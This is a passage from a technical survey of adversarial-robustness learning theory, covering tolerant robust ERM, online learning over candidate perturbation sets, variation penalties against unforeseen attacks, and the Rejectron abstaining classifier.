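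If an attacker moves x by at most r to z, every point that votes on z is within (1 + γ)r of x. A single RERM can have small pockets of error near new examples, and without the vote an attacker could move an input into one. A pocket that fills less than half of the small ball around z does not change the result of the vote.

The final classifier usually lies outside H, but it is only a smoothed version of a member of H. The 2025 paper proves that a learner must sometimes go outside H. It gives a class of VC dimension 1 for which every learner that returns a member of H fails, even with tolerance and when the perturbation sets are ordinary Euclidean balls.

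The vote is unnecessary for classes with a mild geometric property called regularity. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, call a classifier regular if every input lies in some ball of a given size whose points all get the same label. This rules out small pockets of error. For regular classes, they prove that a version of RERM succeeds and returns a member of H. They also extend tolerance beyond balls by adding a margin of width γ around an arbitrary perturbation set.

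Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show that, without tolerance, there are perturbation sets for which every learner fails if it has to return a linear classifier from a class whose boundaries lie within a fixed distance of the origin. They acknowledge that the sets in this proof are unlikely to resemble real perturbations.

When Ashtiani and colleagues introduced tolerance, one of their learners needed a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension d, a great improvement on the 2019 bound. That number also grew with the input dimension p and with log(1 + 1/γ), where γ is the tolerance. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a tolerance of 10%, p·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400.

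Montasser points out that the linear bound from bagging removes the dependence on both p and γ without tolerance. Tolerance therefore no longer has a statistical advantage in the realizable case, but it still has a practical one, because the 2025 algorithm calls RERM once for training, while bagging can require exponentially many calls in d.

Tolerance is also still a sensible way to handle a radius that nobody knows exactly. A developer should set r to the largest radius they consider plausible, because the guarantee doesn't cover changes beyond r. But a small tolerance can't correct a set of the wrong shape, such as a norm ball that leaves out shifted edges.

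### Online learning with a list of candidates

If the developer has a finite list of possible perturbation sets, the learner can use the attacks it sees to learn which ones to trust. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a game in which the learner sees an altered input z and predicts its label. The adversary then reveals the original input x and its correct label y. The adversary also chooses the original inputs, so they don't have to come from a fixed distribution.

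The learner runs one expert for each candidate set on the list. Each expert is an online learner that would make as few mistakes as possible if its candidate were the true set. The learner follows the majority of the experts and removes any that make a mistake. When none are left, it brings them all back and starts a new phase.

Each of the learner's mistakes removes at least half of the remaining experts, so the number of mistakes in a phase grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. The expert with the true set makes at most L mistakes in total, where L is a version of the Littlestone dimension that takes the perturbation set into account. That expert therefore survives some phase among the first L + 1, and the phase it survives never ends. With N candidates, the total number of mistakes is at most roughly

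$$(L + 1)\log_2 N.$$

A list with four norms and 256 radii per norm has 1,024 candidates, so its base-2 logarithm is 10. Doubling the length of the list adds only about L + 1 mistakes. The bound uses the L of the true set, so it holds even if other candidates on the list are impossible to learn.

The earlier online method needed only the correct label after each mistake, but this guarantee also requires someone to recover the unaltered input. That is plausible if a platform can find the original of a doctored photograph, but not if the attacker has the only copy. Ashkezari leaves open whether the learner can do without the original, and whether similar results hold for structured infinite classes of candidates.

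### Training against one set and facing another

The true set may also be missing from the developer's list. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) studies a learner that trains against a source set S but later faces a larger target set T. By the inclusion rule, the loss over T is at least the loss over S, so the learner needs a way to limit the increase.

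They bound it using the classifier's internal features. Let φ(x) be the list of feature values that the network computes for x, and define the variation over a perturbation map N as

$$V(\varphi, N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{z, z' \in N(x)} \|\varphi(z) - \varphi(z')\|_2\right].$$

V(φ, T) is the average, over random inputs, of the largest feature difference between two members of a perturbation set. The loss over T exceeds the loss over S by at most a constant times V(φ, T). The constant depends on how quickly the final layers and the loss function respond to the features.

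The learner can't calculate V(φ, T) because T is unknown. It can calculate V(φ, S), but this helps only if low variation over S implies low variation over T. Dai and colleagues prove that this implication holds for certain linear features when S is a norm ball and T adds a ball in another norm or with a larger radius. The implication fails if S contains only x, since the variation over S is then always zero. They have no proof for neural networks, but they measured the variation of 315 networks for each of two source sets. In every comparison, the variation over T stayed below a modest multiple of the variation over S.

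They then added a penalty for variation over S to adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that one kind of network classified correctly after training against changes of up to 8 levels. In each of the last three columns, an image counts only if the network also classified it correctly under the 8-level attack.

| Training | Unaltered | 8 levels | Also 12 levels | Also warping | Also all other attacks |
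|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.83 | 47.47 | 28.09 | 4.38 | 2.48 |
| With the penalty | 72.91 | 48.84 | 33.69 | 18.62 | 12.59 |

The other attacks also included recolouring and changes of Euclidean length up to 1. The penalty raised accuracy under all the attacks about fivefold, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 10 points. Even with the penalty, only about a quarter of the images that withstood the source attack also withstood the others.

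The penalty worked better with perceptual adversarial training (PAT). For a network trained on AlexNet features, the penalty raised accuracy under the Lagrangian perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8% without lowering accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy under the combination of ℓ∞, ℓ₂, warping and recolouring attacks rose by only one point, to 28.8%.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under a new attack. They show experimentally that lower variation can help against several known attacks, but a developer has no guarantee against an attack that alters features the source set's perturbations do not.

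### Arbitrary test inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) drop the perturbation set and let the attacker replace any test input with any other input. They assume that a fixed rule f in the class H gives every input its correct label, and they judge the prediction on an altered input against that input's own label, not the original's.

A learner can succeed in this setting only if it can abstain and can see the test inputs, without labels, before deciding which to answer. It needs the option to abstain because the training data may not determine the labels of inputs far from any example. If it can't see the test inputs first, an attacker who finds a single error can submit that input again and again.

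Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training examples.
2. Collect a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which the attacker may have chosen with full knowledge of h.
3. Look for another classifier in H that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the batch, counting only inputs that the algorithm has not yet rejected.
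4. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 3. Otherwise, stop and let h label the remaining inputs.

The correct rule f agrees with h on every training example. If the remaining inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would qualify in step 3 and the algorithm would continue. So when the algorithm stops, the remaining inputs that h gets wrong make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so the algorithm stops within 1/ε rounds.

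Rejectron also never rejects a training example. Unaltered test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it rarely rejects those either.

For the class of intervals, seeing the test inputs can let the learner abstain less. Without them, it had to abstain everywhere between the training examples. Suppose again that every training example has the label 0, so that h labels everything 0. If many test inputs lie in one gap between training examples, an interval over that gap fits the training data and disagrees with h on all of those inputs, so Rejectron rejects the gap. If no gap contains many test inputs, Rejectron can label them all, because the true interval lies within one gap and can cause only a few errors.

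For n training examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the errors are at most a fraction

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2(2n)} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

of the batch. If the attacker had altered nothing, Rejectron's final rule would also reject at most this fraction. For thresholds, with ε and δ both 0.05, this requires about 11,800 training examples and as many test inputs. The number grows roughly as d/ε², whereas ordinary learning in the realizable case needs only about d/ε. They prove that, for some classes, no algorithm can avoid this extra cost.

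The guarantee limits how many unaltered inputs the classifier rejects, but not how many altered ones. Suppose an attacker alters 3,000 inputs in a batch of 12,000 and ε is 0.05. At most 600 answers are wrong, and Rejectron rejects at most 600 of the 9,000 unaltered inputs, but it may reject all 3,000 altered ones. If the attacker alters the whole batch, Rejectron can reject everything without violating the guarantee.

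Some rejections are unavoidable when any input is allowed, because the training data may contain no information about an input's correct label. Rejecting an image because of a change that nobody can see is harder to defend, since a person could still label it easily. The guarantee does not distinguish between these cases, so a classifier that rarely gives a wrong answer may still reject every image if an attacker makes invisible changes to all of them.
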